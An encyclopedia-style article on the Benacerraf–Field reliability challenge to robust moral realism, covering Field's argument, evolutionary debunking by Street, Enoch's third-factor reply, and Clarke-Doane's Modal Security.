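# The Benacerraf–Field reliability challenge to robust moral realism

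## The challenge and how it passed from mathematics to morality

The reliability challenge, or Benacerraf–Field challenge, is a problem for anyone who believes in truths that do not depend on us and have no effect on us. If our beliefs about such truths are mostly right, something ought to explain why, and it is hard to see what could. Paul Benacerraf, a philosopher of mathematics, raised the problem about numbers in 1973. Hartry Field gave it its present form in 1989, and in this century philosophers have applied it to ethics, where its main target is robust moral realism.

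### What robust realists hold

Robust moral realism is the view that there are moral truths, that the basic ones do not depend on our minds or practices, that they are not natural facts and cause nothing, and that we know many of them. David Enoch, who defends it in the book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), made the name current. Joshua Schechter, in *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism* (2023), admits to being tempted by the view and splits it into seven theses:

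1. Cognitivism. Moral sentences and thoughts are attempts to describe moral facts, so they can be true or false.
2. Non-error theory. Some things really do have basic moral properties, such as being wrong.
3. Independence. The fundamental moral facts do not depend on our minds, our language or our social practices.
4. Nonnaturalism. Moral properties are not natural properties and do not reduce to them.
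5. Intelligibility of error. People could have had moral beliefs that were largely mistaken.
6. Reliability. The moral claims we accept, at least after reflection and discussion, are true far more often than chance would lead one to expect.
7. Justification. We have good grounds for many of those claims.

Realists claim independence only for the fundamental moral facts. In an example from Schechter's *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics* (2017), I should bring vanilla ice cream to my friends' party partly because they detest strawberry. A realist can agree, while holding that whatever principle makes my friends' tastes matter does not depend on anyone.

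Nonnaturalism implies that moral facts are causally inert, meaning that they have no effects on anything, including what people believe. The rest of the challenge depends on this. When people say that the badness of slavery provoked the movement against it, a robust realist will take this as shorthand for saying that the suffering, which is a natural fact, provoked it.

Most realists of this kind also hold that the basic moral truths are metaphysically necessary, or true in every way the world could have been. On this view, gratuitous cruelty would be wrong however the world had turned out, although which acts are cruel depends on how the world happens to be. If they are right, the basic truths could not have been different while our beliefs stayed the same.

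### Benacerraf's problem about numbers

Benacerraf (1973), in *Mathematical Truth*, began with the sentences "There are at least three large cities older than New York" and "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17". (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 is 1 + 2 + 3.) The sentences seem to have the same form. If certain cities and their ages make the first true, then certain numbers and their sizes should make the second true, which requires numbers to exist. This leads to platonism, the view that numbers are abstract objects that exist independently of us and cause nothing.

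Benacerraf argued that an account of mathematical truth should treat mathematical sentences the same way as the rest of the language, and should allow that we can know some mathematics. He thought almost every account meets one of these requirements by sacrificing the other. Someone who equates truth with derivability from axioms can easily explain mathematical knowledge, since we can check proofs, but must still explain why derivability counts as truth. Platonists can treat mathematical sentences like the rest of the language, but have trouble explaining how we know any mathematics.

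The problem looked severe because of a theory of knowledge popular at the time. Alvin Goldman had proposed in 1967 that a person knows something only if a suitable causal connection links the belief to the fact. He was responding to cases in which someone's well-supported belief turns out true by luck. Benacerraf favoured a version of the theory on which the knower must stand in "some causal relation" to the things the known sentence is about (quoted in Clarke-Doane 2016, *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*). Nobody stands in a causal relation to a number such as 28, so on this view either platonism is false or nobody knows any arithmetic. Benacerraf drew neither conclusion. As Lutz points out in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology* (2020), he offered the problem as a puzzle for realists like himself.

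Almost all philosophers have since given up the causal theory. I can know that the water on the stove will boil, although the future boiling cannot have caused my belief. Goldman allowed for that case by letting a common cause connect the belief to the fact. He also exempted non-empirical truths from the start, so his theory never applied to arithmetic, or to basic moral principles if we know those without observation. Knowledge of general truths and of distant events caused further difficulty for the theory.

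Schechter thinks a different weakness matters more, one that affects any argument built on a necessary condition for knowledge. Even if such an argument succeeds, a realist can say that we have justified true moral beliefs which fall short of knowledge in some technical sense, and keep the rest of the view largely unchanged. Lutz, by contrast, holds that knowledge does require believing something *because* of the fact, in a sense somewhat broader than causation, and that this requirement threatens moral realism more than anything Field proposed in its place.

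### Field's repair

Field restated the challenge without relying on a theory of knowledge. In *Realism, Mathematics and Modality* (1989), he grants the platonist that mathematical objects exist and obey the standard theories, and that we may have good initial reasons to believe in them. He then asks how our beliefs about such remote objects come to fit them so well. He argues that if this appears impossible in principle to explain, we should be less confident that the objects exist, whatever our initial reasons for believing in them.

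As a comparison, Field describes someone who claims that nearly all their beliefs about a remote village in Nepal are true, although nothing connects those beliefs with what happens there. We don't need a definition of knowledge to find this claim incredible. In a passage Lutz quotes, Field writes that we should accept such a thing "only as a last resort".

The words "in principle" matter because the mere lack of an explanation cannot discredit a belief. People were entitled to trust their eyes long before anyone could explain how vision works. Field objects that platonists seem to have ruled out every possible explanation. He does not demand one that would satisfy a sceptic. We explain the reliability of perception by evolution and neuroscience, even though we rely on perception to learn about both. Clarke-Doane stresses how much this helps Field, since platonists cannot dismiss him as a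 general sceptic if he asks for no more than we can give in the case of perception.

Clarke-Doane also notes that the challenge arises from truths that are independent of us, causally and otherwise, rather than from abstract objects. A moral realist may believe in no peculiar objects, only in people and their actions, some of which are wrong. Field's question still arises if that wrongness is independent of us and causally inert.

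### The challenge to moral realists

Enoch, himself a realist, puts that question to realists. He had argued in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010) that philosophers disagree about what the worry over moral knowledge is, and he gives his considered statement of it in chapter 7 of *Taking Morality Seriously*. The normative judgments we accept (judgments about what is good, or what someone has reason to do) are very often true, and those we reject are very often false. So our judgments and the normative truths correlate. A realist who cannot explain this accepts "an unexplained striking correlation, and this may just be too much to believe". Enoch considers this the strongest form of the epistemological objection to his view, and thinks he can answer it by appealing to evolution. Sharon Street had earlier used evolution to attack realism, and Enoch takes the unexplained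 correlation to be the real force of that attack.

Baras (2016), in *Our Reliability Is in Principle Explainable*, lays out Field's reasoning so that it fits any subject whose truths cause nothing. For morality it runs:

1. The robust realist holds that (a) there are moral truths; (b) we have moral beliefs; (c) the beliefs neither cause nor constitute the truths; (d) the truths neither cause nor constitute the beliefs; and (e) the beliefs and the truths correlate.
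2. This correlation is striking.
3. If the realist is right, the correlation appears to have no possible explanation.
4. When a theory implies a striking correlation that appears to have no possible explanation, we have strong reason to think the theory false.
5. So we have strong reason to reject at least one of (a) to (e).

The argument depends most on premise 3, which Baras later rejects. Its support comes from (c) and (d). People are usually right about whether it is raining because the facts cause their beliefs, as when rain makes them wet. They are usually right about what counts as money in their country because their beliefs, or the practices those beliefs belong to, make it money. Nonnaturalism rules out the first kind of explanation for morality, and Independence rules out the second. Unless the match between moral beliefs and moral facts is a brute coincidence, some further thing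 must account for both. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation, and Enoch offers one.

Schechter asks how we came to have a mental mechanism with the correct moral principles built into it, when their correctness had no influence on the process. This is easily confused with the question of how our moral thinking delivers true verdicts. We could answer that second question by supposing that the mechanism has roughly correct principles built into it and that we apply them to cases. A robust realist can accept this explanation, but it doesn't explain how we came to have a mechanism with correct principles.

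### How striking is the match?

A fact can be improbable without being striking. Any particular sequence of twenty fair coin tosses has a chance of about one in a million, yet nobody rethinks their view of coins when one comes up. Baras imagines two coins, each tossed a hundred times, that land in exactly the same sequence. That match is no less likely than any particular run of a hundred tosses, but anyone who saw it would start looking for a hidden connection. Schechter concedes that he has no general theory of which facts are striking in this way, and Baras has since argued that there may be no such special class. Baras also points out a difference between the coins and the moral case. We can look at both coins and see that they match, but nobody has compared our moral beliefs with the moral facts and found that they agree; the realist's own theory implies that they do.

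Suppose someone answers twenty yes-or-no moral questions in a way that has nothing to do with the moral truth. If each answer is as likely to be right as wrong, independently of the others, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. Of these, 190 have exactly eighteen right answers, 20 have nineteen and one has all twenty. The probability of matching the truth on at least eighteen questions is therefore 211/1,048,576, or about 1 in 5,000.

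A realist may reject both assumptions. Moral answers depend on one another, so if suffering is bad, anyone who thinks it is will get many questions right. In the extreme case, where a single principle decides all twenty, there is only one guess to make and an even chance of a perfect score. The assumption of equal odds is also doubtful. If biology or upbringing made one answer to each question nearly inevitable, and the true answer could not have been otherwise, it is unclear what the figure of one half is supposed to measure. Schechter's version of the reliability claim at least allows for dependence between answers. He compares whole moral views and says that ours is much closer to the true one than a random coherent view probably would be. That is still a lot to leave unexplained, though nobody can calculate a figure like 1 in 5,000 from it.

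### What the realist stands to lose

Suppose no explanation is possible. To see what follows, we need to distinguish two ways that evidence can count against a belief. Say I believe that my train leaves at nine because I read it in the timetable. If I learn that the timetable is last year's, this undermines my belief by removing the support for it, without showing that the train leaves at some other time. If the driver tells me that the train leaves at half past nine, this rebuts my belief, because it is evidence that the belief is false.

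Field wrote of undermining, but Sjölin Wirling (2019), in *What is Field's Epistemological Objection to Platonism?*, shows that he leaves open which beliefs are undermined. On one reading, they are the beliefs of ordinary mathematics, and we should reject platonism because, if it were true, we would no longer be entitled to believe that 2 + 2 = 4. This reading needs a substantial claim about justification, which several critics deny. On the other reading, the objection threatens only the belief in platonic objects. The lack of an explanation for our reliability might rebut that belief or merely undermine it, but Sjölin Wirling finds that nobody has properly worked out how it would do either.

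In ethics, the difference is between losing our justification for thinking torture is wrong and losing only a theory of what its wrongness consists in. Schechter concludes only that realism has a disadvantage, which other arguments for the view could outweigh. Lutz replies that an argument of this kind has little to do with knowledge or justification. Critics also complain that realists cannot explain why two situations alike in every natural respect must be alike morally, and everyone classes that as a problem in metaphysics. Lutz has a point about how to classify the argument, but a theory that leaves a large coincidence unexplained is in some trouble whichever branch of philosophy the problem belongs to.

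### Harman's challenge

Gilbert Harman's objection in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) sounds similar. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "there is a proton". The best explanation of that thought includes a proton. Someone else sees children set a cat on fire and thinks that what they are doing is wrong. The observer's psychology and upbringing can explain this thought, apparently without any moral fact. Harman infers that we have no reason to believe in moral facts, because they don't help explain what we observe.

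Harman asks what justifies belief in moral facts at all, and Field's question remains even after Harman's is answered. Enoch, for instance, replies to Harman that we cannot seriously deliberate about what to do without assuming that there are truths about what we should do, and that this justifies the assumption even if it explains no observation. Even if Enoch is right, his argument does not explain why our beliefs match those truths. Schechter imagines an oracle with an excellent record who announces that our moral beliefs are highly reliable. The announcement would give us strong evidence that our beliefs are reliable without explaining why they are.

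### Ways out that give up robust realism

The challenge arises from holding several claims together, so one can escape it by giving up at least one of them. Error theorists give up Non-error theory. They hold that we use moral talk to try to describe moral facts, but that nothing has any moral properties, so they have no successful moral beliefs to explain. Those who think morality depends on our minds give up Independence, as Street recommends. If our attitudes make the moral facts, it is unsurprising that we are often right about them. Naturalists give up Nonnaturalism. If being right just is satisfying people's preferences as fully as possible, for example, then moral facts have effects like other natural facts, and may have caused our beliefs about them.

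Pluralists say that many seemingly conflicting moral outlooks are each true of some part of moral reality. On this view, a society that condemned gratuitous suffering except on Tuesdays would be correct about its own kind of wrongness. Pluralists therefore reject Non-plenitude, the claim in Schechter's 2017 list that only a few coherent ways of judging actions are correct. In the 2023 list, the thesis they reject is Intelligibility of error, since on their view we could hardly have gone badly wrong. Field accepts the corresponding view of mathematics as a solution to his problem.

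Schechter doubts that all these views avoid the challenge. Moral facts could depend on our minds in very many ways, and it also seems striking, and needs explaining, that they depend in a way that makes most of our moral beliefs true rather than, say, their negations. Naturalists can say that moral facts caused our beliefs, but they still have to show that the facts did so, and an evolutionary account of where the beliefs came from might make that harder.

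This seems right against the naturalist but less convincing against the mind-dependent view, at least where that view holds that an act is wrong because we would condemn it on reflection. The match is then part of what the theory says wrongness is, so there may be no coincidence to explain. Even if other views did face the same challenge, that would not give the robust realist an explanation. It might weaken the inference from the lack of an explanation to the falsity of realism, but logic and mathematics are better comparisons for that purpose, because versions of the same challenge arise there and few people are prepared to give up realism about them.

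## Evolution and the attempts to explain moral reliability

Unlike Field's argument, the best-known recent attack on moral realism depends on where our beliefs came from. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argued that natural selection has heavily shaped what humans value. Realists must therefore explain how this influence relates to the moral truth, and she thinks they have no acceptable answer.

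### Street's dilemma

Across cultures and periods, people have tended to think that they have reason to stay alive and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. A creature with the opposite values would endanger itself and attack its young, and so would leave few descendants. Street argues that selection acted on simpler tendencies that we share with other animals, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, and that these tendencies shaped our considered judgments. She does not suppose that genes code for moral opinions. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel called on to kill children who were not their own, and the mothers might not resent them for it. Street grants that the biology is speculative and makes her argument conditional on some account of roughly this kind being true.

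A realist could say that selection had no relation to moral truth. Street says that forming our values would then be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive at the true values, but there are so many possible sets that doing so would be an extraordinary fluke. She argues that we cannot count on centuries of reflection to have corrected our values, because in reflecting we can only test value judgments against other value judgments. If selection skewed all of them, we have been checking bad judgments against bad ones. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, also denies that moral reflection is independent of evolutionary influence.

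A realist may instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account. She treats it as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival, the adaptive link account. According to the rival, value judgments helped our ancestors because of the behaviour they prompted, whether or not the judgments were true. For example, ancestors who thought they should look after their children tended to do so, and therefore left more descendants.

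She finds the rival better on every count. It is simpler, since it does without moral truths. It is also clearer. We can see why an animal needs to notice a fire or a predator, but not why it would need to notice an irreducible moral truth, which can't physically harm it. Finally, it explains more. People tend to care less about outsiders, which many of us now think is a mistake. That makes sense if selection rewarded helping relatives and those likely to return the favour, but not if it rewarded seeing the moral truth.

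Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to tracking theories all fail. Even if he is right, a tracking account suits naturalists better than robust realists. If moral facts cause nothing, it is hard to see how detecting them could have helped anyone survive.

### What evolution adds to the challenge

Schechter thinks that evolution makes the reliability challenge vivid but adds nothing to it, at least against non-naturalists. If we had a good explanation of our moral reliability, learning that our moral capacities evolved would not worry us. And the evolutionary story rules out only explanations that a broadly scientific view of the world had already ruled out.

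He also rejects the idea that our beliefs are in trouble because irrelevant causes shaped them. Boredom once led him to browse the internet, where he read about the red-spotted newt. His boredom had nothing to do with the truth about newts, but that is no reason to give up what he learned. One could try to restrict the idea to exclude such cases, but he doubts that any version of it is correct.

The reliability challenge does not seem to depend on evolution. If our moral beliefs came entirely from upbringing, a robust realist would still have to explain why they were mostly true. Evolution matters more to answering the challenge, because an explanation of how we came to have true moral beliefs has to begin with what produced them.

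### Enoch's third factor

Street claims that a realist who sees any relation between selection and moral truth must accept the tracking account. Enoch's explanation is meant as a counterexample. In outline:

1. Selection favours behaviour that promotes survival.
2. It does this partly by disposing us to think such behaviour good, since people tend to do what they think good.
3. Survival is at least somewhat good.
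4. So behaviour that promotes survival is usually at least somewhat good.
5. So selection has disposed us towards beliefs that are often true.

Korman and Locke (2020) think the strategy fails. In *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, they illustrate it with the belief that feeding one's children is good, and the example extends to caring for them in general. Children are more likely to survive if their parents care for them. This fact helps to explain the belief that such care is good, because ancestors who were inclined to think well of caring for their children did more of it, and more of their children survived and inherited the inclination. The same fact helps to make the belief true, because if survival is good, then caring for children is good at least to the extent that it keeps them alive.

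The third factor is therefore an ordinary natural fact about what keeps children alive. It causes the belief that caring for children is good and, together with the goodness of survival, makes such care good. Neither the belief nor the goodness produces the other. Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony, borrowing Leibniz's name for the way God supposedly keeps minds and bodies coordinated without either affecting the other.

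Enoch's explanation has to allow for some error. Favouring one's own group probably also helped our ancestors to survive. His premise implies that helping insiders is somewhat good, which is plausible, but it doesn't imply that outsiders matter less. Realists can accept that selection left us with the false belief that they do, because realists claim only that we do much better than chance. They still have to explain how we came to correct such beliefs, and the obvious candidate is reflection. Street's objection to reflection has less force here, since she assumed that the judgments we began with were mostly false, whereas many of them were true if Enoch is right.

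### Rights, pleasure and pain

Other realists use the same strategy with a different moral premise. Erik Wielenberg, in *On the Evolutionary Debunking of Morality* (2010), applies it to rights. A creature needs certain mental capacities to believe that it has rights, and Wielenberg holds that having those capacities is enough to give it rights, so the capacities account for both the belief and the fact that makes it true.

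Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* (2011) appeals to pleasure and pain. Selection made us enjoy things that helped our ancestors to reproduce, such as nutritious food and the welfare of our children, and we came to value what we enjoy. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, then selection made these things good for us by making them pleasant. Enoch's account instead requires that the things selection favoured were already good.

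Some evolved tendencies don't work through pleasure and pain, but Skarsaune thinks these have a weaker hold on us. For instance, Christian ethics rejects retaliation, and most people he knows reject treating outsiders worse.

Street had foreseen an appeal to pain. She argued that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature feeling it is moved to avoid it, so the badness of pain depends on our attitudes. Skarsaune answers that realists never denied this kind of dependence. Whether a sensation hurts may depend on how we react to it, but realists hold that pain, when it occurs, is bad whatever anyone believes about it.

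If pleasure is not usually good, or pain not usually bad, then Skarsaune says a great many of our beliefs about value are false, including the belief that a headache gives us a reason to take an aspirin. Realism predicts widespread error in that case, but this is no objection to it, because the prediction would be correct. This is a good answer to the charge that realism leads to scepticism. It does less to answer Field, because knowing what follows if pleasure is good, and what follows if it isn't, does not explain why our belief that it is good should be true.

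### Is the explanation circular?

Enoch's critics object to the premise that survival is good. He presumably believes it because of the same moral judgment whose reliability he is trying to explain, and creatures with other values could use the same argument for theirs. Street also imagines people who had evolved like social insects and valued their own lives only for their use to the community. Their philosophers could say that serving the community is good, that selection led them to think so, and that this is why they are right. The lion-like men could explain in the same way how they came to be right about killing other men's children. If creatures with any evolved moral code could defend it like this, the fact that we can defend ours like this does not count in its favor.

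Realists reply that Field asked for an explanation of our reliability, not a justification of our beliefs, so the answer may use moral premises, as Schechter points out. If the insect-like people's premise is false, they have not explained anything, however much their reasoning resembles ours. They would say the same about us. The reply shows that a realist could have a correct explanation, but it gives nobody a reason to trust one moral code over another.

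Korman and Locke also reject the charge of begging the question. If we could never rely on a claim that an opponent disputes, a single determined sceptic could deprive us of all our beliefs. If we needed independent evidence for a source before trusting it, we would need evidence for the source of that evidence too, and so on forever. They argue that a ban on all circular reasoning would lead to scepticism about far more than morality.

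In *Explaining Our Moral Reliability*, Dogramaci (2016) looks for a more exact version of the complaint. He starts from Allan Gibbard's idea of a trivial vindication, in which we state a judgment and then add an account of why creatures like us would make it. Dogramaci proposes that we have not adequately explained a method's reliability if we use the method to supply premises that, by themselves, entail most of what it leads us to believe. For example, we could not explain our reliability about mathematics by stating a few axioms from which most of our mathematics follows.

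By this test, a realist may not assume that our life-affirming moral beliefs are mostly true. Enoch's premise that survival is good is weaker, since it implies little about promises or fairness. It also explains less. In his own defence of realism, Dogramaci argues that any standard strict enough to rule out an explanation of our moral reliability would also rule out an explanation of why induction is reliable. Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, and he thinks it would be absurd to give it up.

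Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, have no major objection to Enoch's explanation but suspect that it is too easy to give. Every belief has some cause, so anyone who makes the relevant moral assumptions can explain why their beliefs match the facts. This is slightly unfair to Enoch, who derives many of our moral beliefs from one assumption rather than assuming each separately, but his explanation still depends on that assumption.

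### Why should selection favour something good?

Schechter considers a third-factor explanation the most plausible direct answer to the challenge. He adds that it may leave something unexplained, namely why the thing that selection aims at should be good. (Selection has no aims, strictly speaking. The point is that it favours whatever promotes survival and reproduction.)

Enoch makes progress by reducing the many matches between moral belief and moral fact to one. He now needs to explain only why our belief that survival is good is true. But selection would have led us to value survival whether or not it was good, and Enoch's explanation assumes that it is.

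A realist could say that the goodness of survival is a necessary truth and needs no explanation. That might explain why survival is good, but not why selection led us to a necessary truth rather than a necessary falsehood. Or the realist could say that things are good *because* selection favours them. Killoren (2021), in *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke*, finds this highly implausible. On this view, if we discovered that neglecting children had been adaptive for our ancestors, we would have to revise our opinion of neglect.

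Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, in *The Moral Fixed Points* (2014), hold that certain moral claims are conceptual truths, and that people whose views were far enough from the moral truth would not be thinking about morality at all. This would limit how wrong anyone could be about it. Schechter objects that people within the limit could still be quite unreliable, so we would need to explain why we are as reliable as we think we are. We would also need to explain why we have moral concepts, which pick out something important, rather than the concepts of people whose views fall outside the limit. Even if the proposal worked for morality, it would not explain how we are reliable about what we ought to do all things considered, because that concept seems to place few limits on what people can believe. Lutz doubts that there are any such conceptual truths. Someone who thinks killing is good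 is badly wrong, but does not seem confused in the way that someone who believes in married bachelors is.

### Must the facts explain the beliefs?

Some critics think a third factor could never be enough, because moral facts would still play no part in explaining what we believe. Lutz puts the argument like this:

1. We know something without inferring it only if there is a direct explanatory connection between the fact and the mental states on which we base our belief.
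2. Non-natural moral facts never directly explain our mental states.
3. So we cannot know any non-natural moral fact without inferring it.

We could be in these mental states, such as visual experiences, even if the belief were false. When I see that there is a cat on the mat, the cat causes the experience on which I base my belief. Lutz contrasts this with Connie, whom a stage hypnotist has conditioned to believe, whenever a bell rings, that methane is a compound of carbon and hydrogen. The hypnotist picked the claim at random. Methane necessarily has that composition, so Connie's belief could not have been false, yet she is right only by accident. Lutz thinks this is because her belief has nothing to do with the chemical fact.

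He insists on a *direct* connection because, if a common cause were enough, every belief would be connected to every fact through the Big Bang. He thinks a common cause gives us knowledge only when we infer one thing from another, as when we see a fire and conclude that smoke is coming out of the chimney. His conclusion leaves room for inferred moral knowledge, but we would have to infer it from non-moral premises, and he doubts that anyone can get from an "is" to an "ought".

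However, the Big Bang is a poor comparison for Enoch's third factor. The Big Bang may have helped to cause both a belief and a fact, but it doesn't explain why the two agree. Enoch's factor does explain their agreement, provided that survival is good.

Korman and Locke have an example that avoids this difficulty. Jack believes that protons leave streaks in cloud chambers because some Martians told him so. He then discovers that the Martians had done no physics and just liked the sound of the word "proton". He should give up the belief. Now suppose he learns, in some ordinary way, that a proton has just passed through a cloud chamber. Without looking, he concludes that there is a streak in it, and there is. The proton explains both his belief and the streak that makes it true. Jack still shouldn't believe that there is a streak, because he relies on a principle that he got from the Martians.

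According to robust realism, survival's being good plays no part in explaining why we believe it is good. Enoch's premise therefore looks worryingly similar to Jack's principle. Korman and Locke conclude that once we admit that our moral beliefs neither explain the moral facts nor are explained by them, we are no longer entitled to use those beliefs in a third-factor explanation. They think realists must show how moral facts could explain our beliefs, perhaps by identifying moral facts with natural facts or by supposing that a designer who knew the moral facts guided evolution.

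A robust realist might reply that Jack's case differs from ours because he knows that physicists have a better way of finding out about protons, while nobody has a better source of moral beliefs with which to compare ours. This difference may be a reason to treat moral beliefs more leniently, but it does not explain how they are connected to the moral facts.

The rule that Jack breaks is also hard to state. We cannot require every belief to explain or be explained by the fact it concerns, because that would rule out our belief about the smoke from the chimney. Korman and Locke suggest that we should give up a belief about some subject if we think it neither explains nor is explained by any facts about that subject. This rule lets us keep our belief about the smoke, because smoke we saw in the past explains it. But it would require robust realists to give up their moral beliefs, because on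 their view no moral fact explains any moral belief.

Killoren asks what counts as a subject. Scientists believe that the sun will burn out in five billion years, but no fact about the distant future explains why they believe it. If the distant future is a subject, a strict reading of the rule would require them to give up this belief. On a more lenient reading, a belief is acceptable if it has the right connection to facts within *some* subject it belongs to. The belief about the sun is then acceptable, because it also belongs to physics, and facts of physics help explain it.

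Killoren argues that robust realists can satisfy the lenient rule by accepting what he calls moral occasionalism. The name comes from philosophers such as Malebranche, who held that our minds and the world do not affect each other, and that God makes them match. In Harman's case of the burning cat, the cat's pain both makes the act wrong and leads the observer to think it wrong. Ethics studies both moral facts and the natural facts that make them obtain, so facts within the subject of ethics explain our moral beliefs. Killoren thinks Enoch's explanation is less useful here because evolutionary history and moral facts do not form a unified subject. But the two explanations are compatible, since evolution may have made us respond to the cat's pain as we do.

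Killoren does not claim to have shown that moral occasionalism is true, or that no debunking argument applies to it. The lenient rule also permits Jack's reasoning, because his belief about the streak belongs to physics and a fact of physics, the passage of the proton, helps to explain it. So the lenient rule cannot fully explain what is wrong with Jack's reasoning, and the same fault may affect moral occasionalism. The occasionalist needs the principle that causing pain is wrong, just as Enoch needs the principle that survival is good, and on the robust realist's view the truth of neither principle explains why we believe it.

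## Clarke-Doane's answer and his case for pluralism

Lutz, like Korman and Locke, thinks that realists must connect moral beliefs with moral facts. Clarke-Doane suspects that realists don't need to. He asks what kind of explanation of our reliability Field could want, and can find none that both is one realists clearly cannot give and is one whose absence should make us give up our moral beliefs.

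### Safety, sensitivity and Modal Security

A belief is safe if we could not easily have had a false belief on the matter by the same method. Someone who happens to look at a stopped clock when it is right has a true belief about the time, but the belief is not safe, because they could easily have looked ten minutes later. A belief is sensitive if we would not have held it, by the same method, had it been false. If a man who overrates himself in everything believes that he drives well, his belief is not sensitive even if it is true, because he would still have held it if he drove badly.

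Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, refine the definition of safety so that a safe belief is one whose method could not easily have produced a false belief about the same question or any sufficiently similar one. Suppose someone works out tips by a faulty rule that happens to give the right answer for 20% of $9.98. The rule could not easily have given a different answer to that question, and the right answer could not have been different. But the bill could easily have been different, and then the rule might have given a wrong answer, so the person's belief about the tip is not safe.

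In 2016 Clarke-Doane used these ideas to state Modal Security: if information undermines all our beliefs of some kind, it does so by giving us reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe. The principle covers only undermining, so evidence that a belief is false can still rebut that belief. Typical cases of undermining seem to fit. If we learn that a pill gave us our moral beliefs at random, we learn that they are not safe, because we could easily have had different ones. If the man learns that he overrates himself, he learns that his belief about his driving is not sensitive.

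Clarke-Doane and Baras apply the principle to single beliefs. They also drop the word "by". In their version, evidence that undermines a belief must give us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe, but that reason need not be what undermines it.

### How moral beliefs pass

Clarke-Doane and Baras understand a basic moral truth as a true claim that anything with certain natural features has a certain moral property. Most realists think such truths are metaphysically necessary. To judge whether a belief is sensitive, we normally look at the possible situations most like ours in which it is false, and ask whether we would still hold it. If the belief is necessarily true, there are no such situations, so on the standard account of counterfactuals it automatically counts as sensitive.

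Field pointed out that we can sensibly discuss what would follow if some mathematical axiom were false, even if it is necessarily true. Clarke-Doane replies that if a belief is undermined whenever we would still hold it were it false, then beliefs nobody worries about are undermined too. For example, we believe that atoms arranged in the shape of a car make up a car. If, impossibly, they did not, everything would look the same and we would still believe it. By this standard, we would have to doubt that there are cars.

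Moral beliefs about particular people are sensitive in the ordinary way. If Hitler had not been wicked, he would have behaved differently, and we would have thought differently of him.

A belief is safe only if the truth could not easily have been different while we believed the same thing, and we could not easily have believed something different while the truth stayed the same. The necessity of moral truths guarantees the first condition, and Clarke-Doane thinks that evolution may guarantee the second. Critics of realism often say that our ancestors would have come to think it bad to kill their own children whether or not it was. If so, we could not easily have lacked that belief. Clarke-Doane notes the irony that an evolutionary debunking argument may be a sign that the beliefs it challenges are safe. If we build our moral theories from these core beliefs by safe reasoning, the theories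 may also be safe.

He acknowledges that the evolutionary part of this is speculative. Street's lion-like people don't threaten it much, since our species would have needed a very different history to end up like them. Cultural differences are more worrying. Clarke-Doane and Baras quote Braddock, Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong, who argue that cultural selection can easily produce divergent moral systems that all hold societies together. The belief that we should care for our children may therefore be much safer than our beliefs about punishment or property.

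### The probability of being right

One could object that our beliefs are very unlikely to match the moral facts. Clarke-Doane replies as follows. Let p be a basic moral truth. Since p is necessary, Pr(p) = 1. If evolution made belief in p hard to avoid, then Pr(we believe p) ≈ 1, so Pr(p and we believe p) ≈ 1.

This changes the example of the twenty moral questions, where someone whose answers were unrelated to the truth had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting at least eighteen right. Suppose instead that our twenty answers are all necessarily true, and that we had a 99% chance of arriving at each. On average, 0.2 of our answers would then have come out differently. The chance of three or more coming out differently is at most 1 in 15, because a higher chance would push the average above 0.2. So we had at least a 14 in 15 chance of getting eighteen or more right.

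The result depends entirely on the assumption that our answers are true. If they are all necessarily false, the same calculation gives at least a 14 in 15 chance of getting eighteen or more *wrong*. Clarke-Doane is entitled to assume that they are true, because Field grants this for the sake of argument. Clarke-Doane admits that some religious believers could defend their beliefs in the same way, and that the defence does not show that anyone's beliefs are true or justified. It shows that if evolution was bound to give us these beliefs, and they are true, we were bound to be right, but it doesn't explain why the beliefs evolution was bound to give us are the true ones.

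Clarke-Doane would say that this further demand is unclear. If calling our reliability "improbable" means that we should not be confident of it, then the claim just repeats Field's conclusion.

### The stuck machine and the hypnotist

Clarke-Doane tests Modal Security with an imagined machine that sorts sentences into logically valid and invalid ones. Its earlier verdicts have all proved correct. It labels the last five sentences valid. We believe it, and we have no other beliefs about validity. A trusted source then tells us that the machine was stuck for those five. Surely we should stop believing its verdicts. But if the sentences are valid, they are necessarily valid, and a stuck machine could not easily have labelled them anything else. So our beliefs seem to be both sensitive and safe, even though we have learned something that undermines them.

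Clarke-Doane replies that we could easily have given the machine an invalid sentence, which it would have labelled valid. We could therefore easily have had a false belief of the same kind, so our beliefs are not safe. He sees no reason to give up the beliefs if we know that no invalid sentence could easily have come up.

This is a good answer, but it makes it harder to show that moral beliefs are safe. Selection may also have given us the false belief that outsiders matter less. If the question of how to treat outsiders is similar enough to the question of how to treat our children, then even our belief about children is not safe. Clarke-Doane and Baras have no general account of which questions are similar enough, or of where one method ends and another begins. They concede that we can always describe the method behind our moral beliefs so that the beliefs turn out unsafe, but add that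 we can also always describe it so that they turn out safe, if true.

Connie, whose belief about methane was induced by hypnosis, is a harder case. Lutz argues that this accidentally true belief is both safe and sensitive, because her method can produce only this belief, which is necessarily true. One might object that the hypnotist could easily have chosen a falsehood. Lutz replies that this concerns how Connie came to have her method, not what the method produces.

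Clarke-Doane and Baras think our intuitions about such cases mislead us. If someone hallucinates a glass of water, nothing connects their belief with any real glass, and this matters because hallucinating is an unreliable way to find out about glasses. They suggest we wrongly extend the demand for a connection to truths that cause nothing. In their view, it is better to have a safe and sensitive belief with no connection to the truth than a connected belief that is neither safe nor sensitive.

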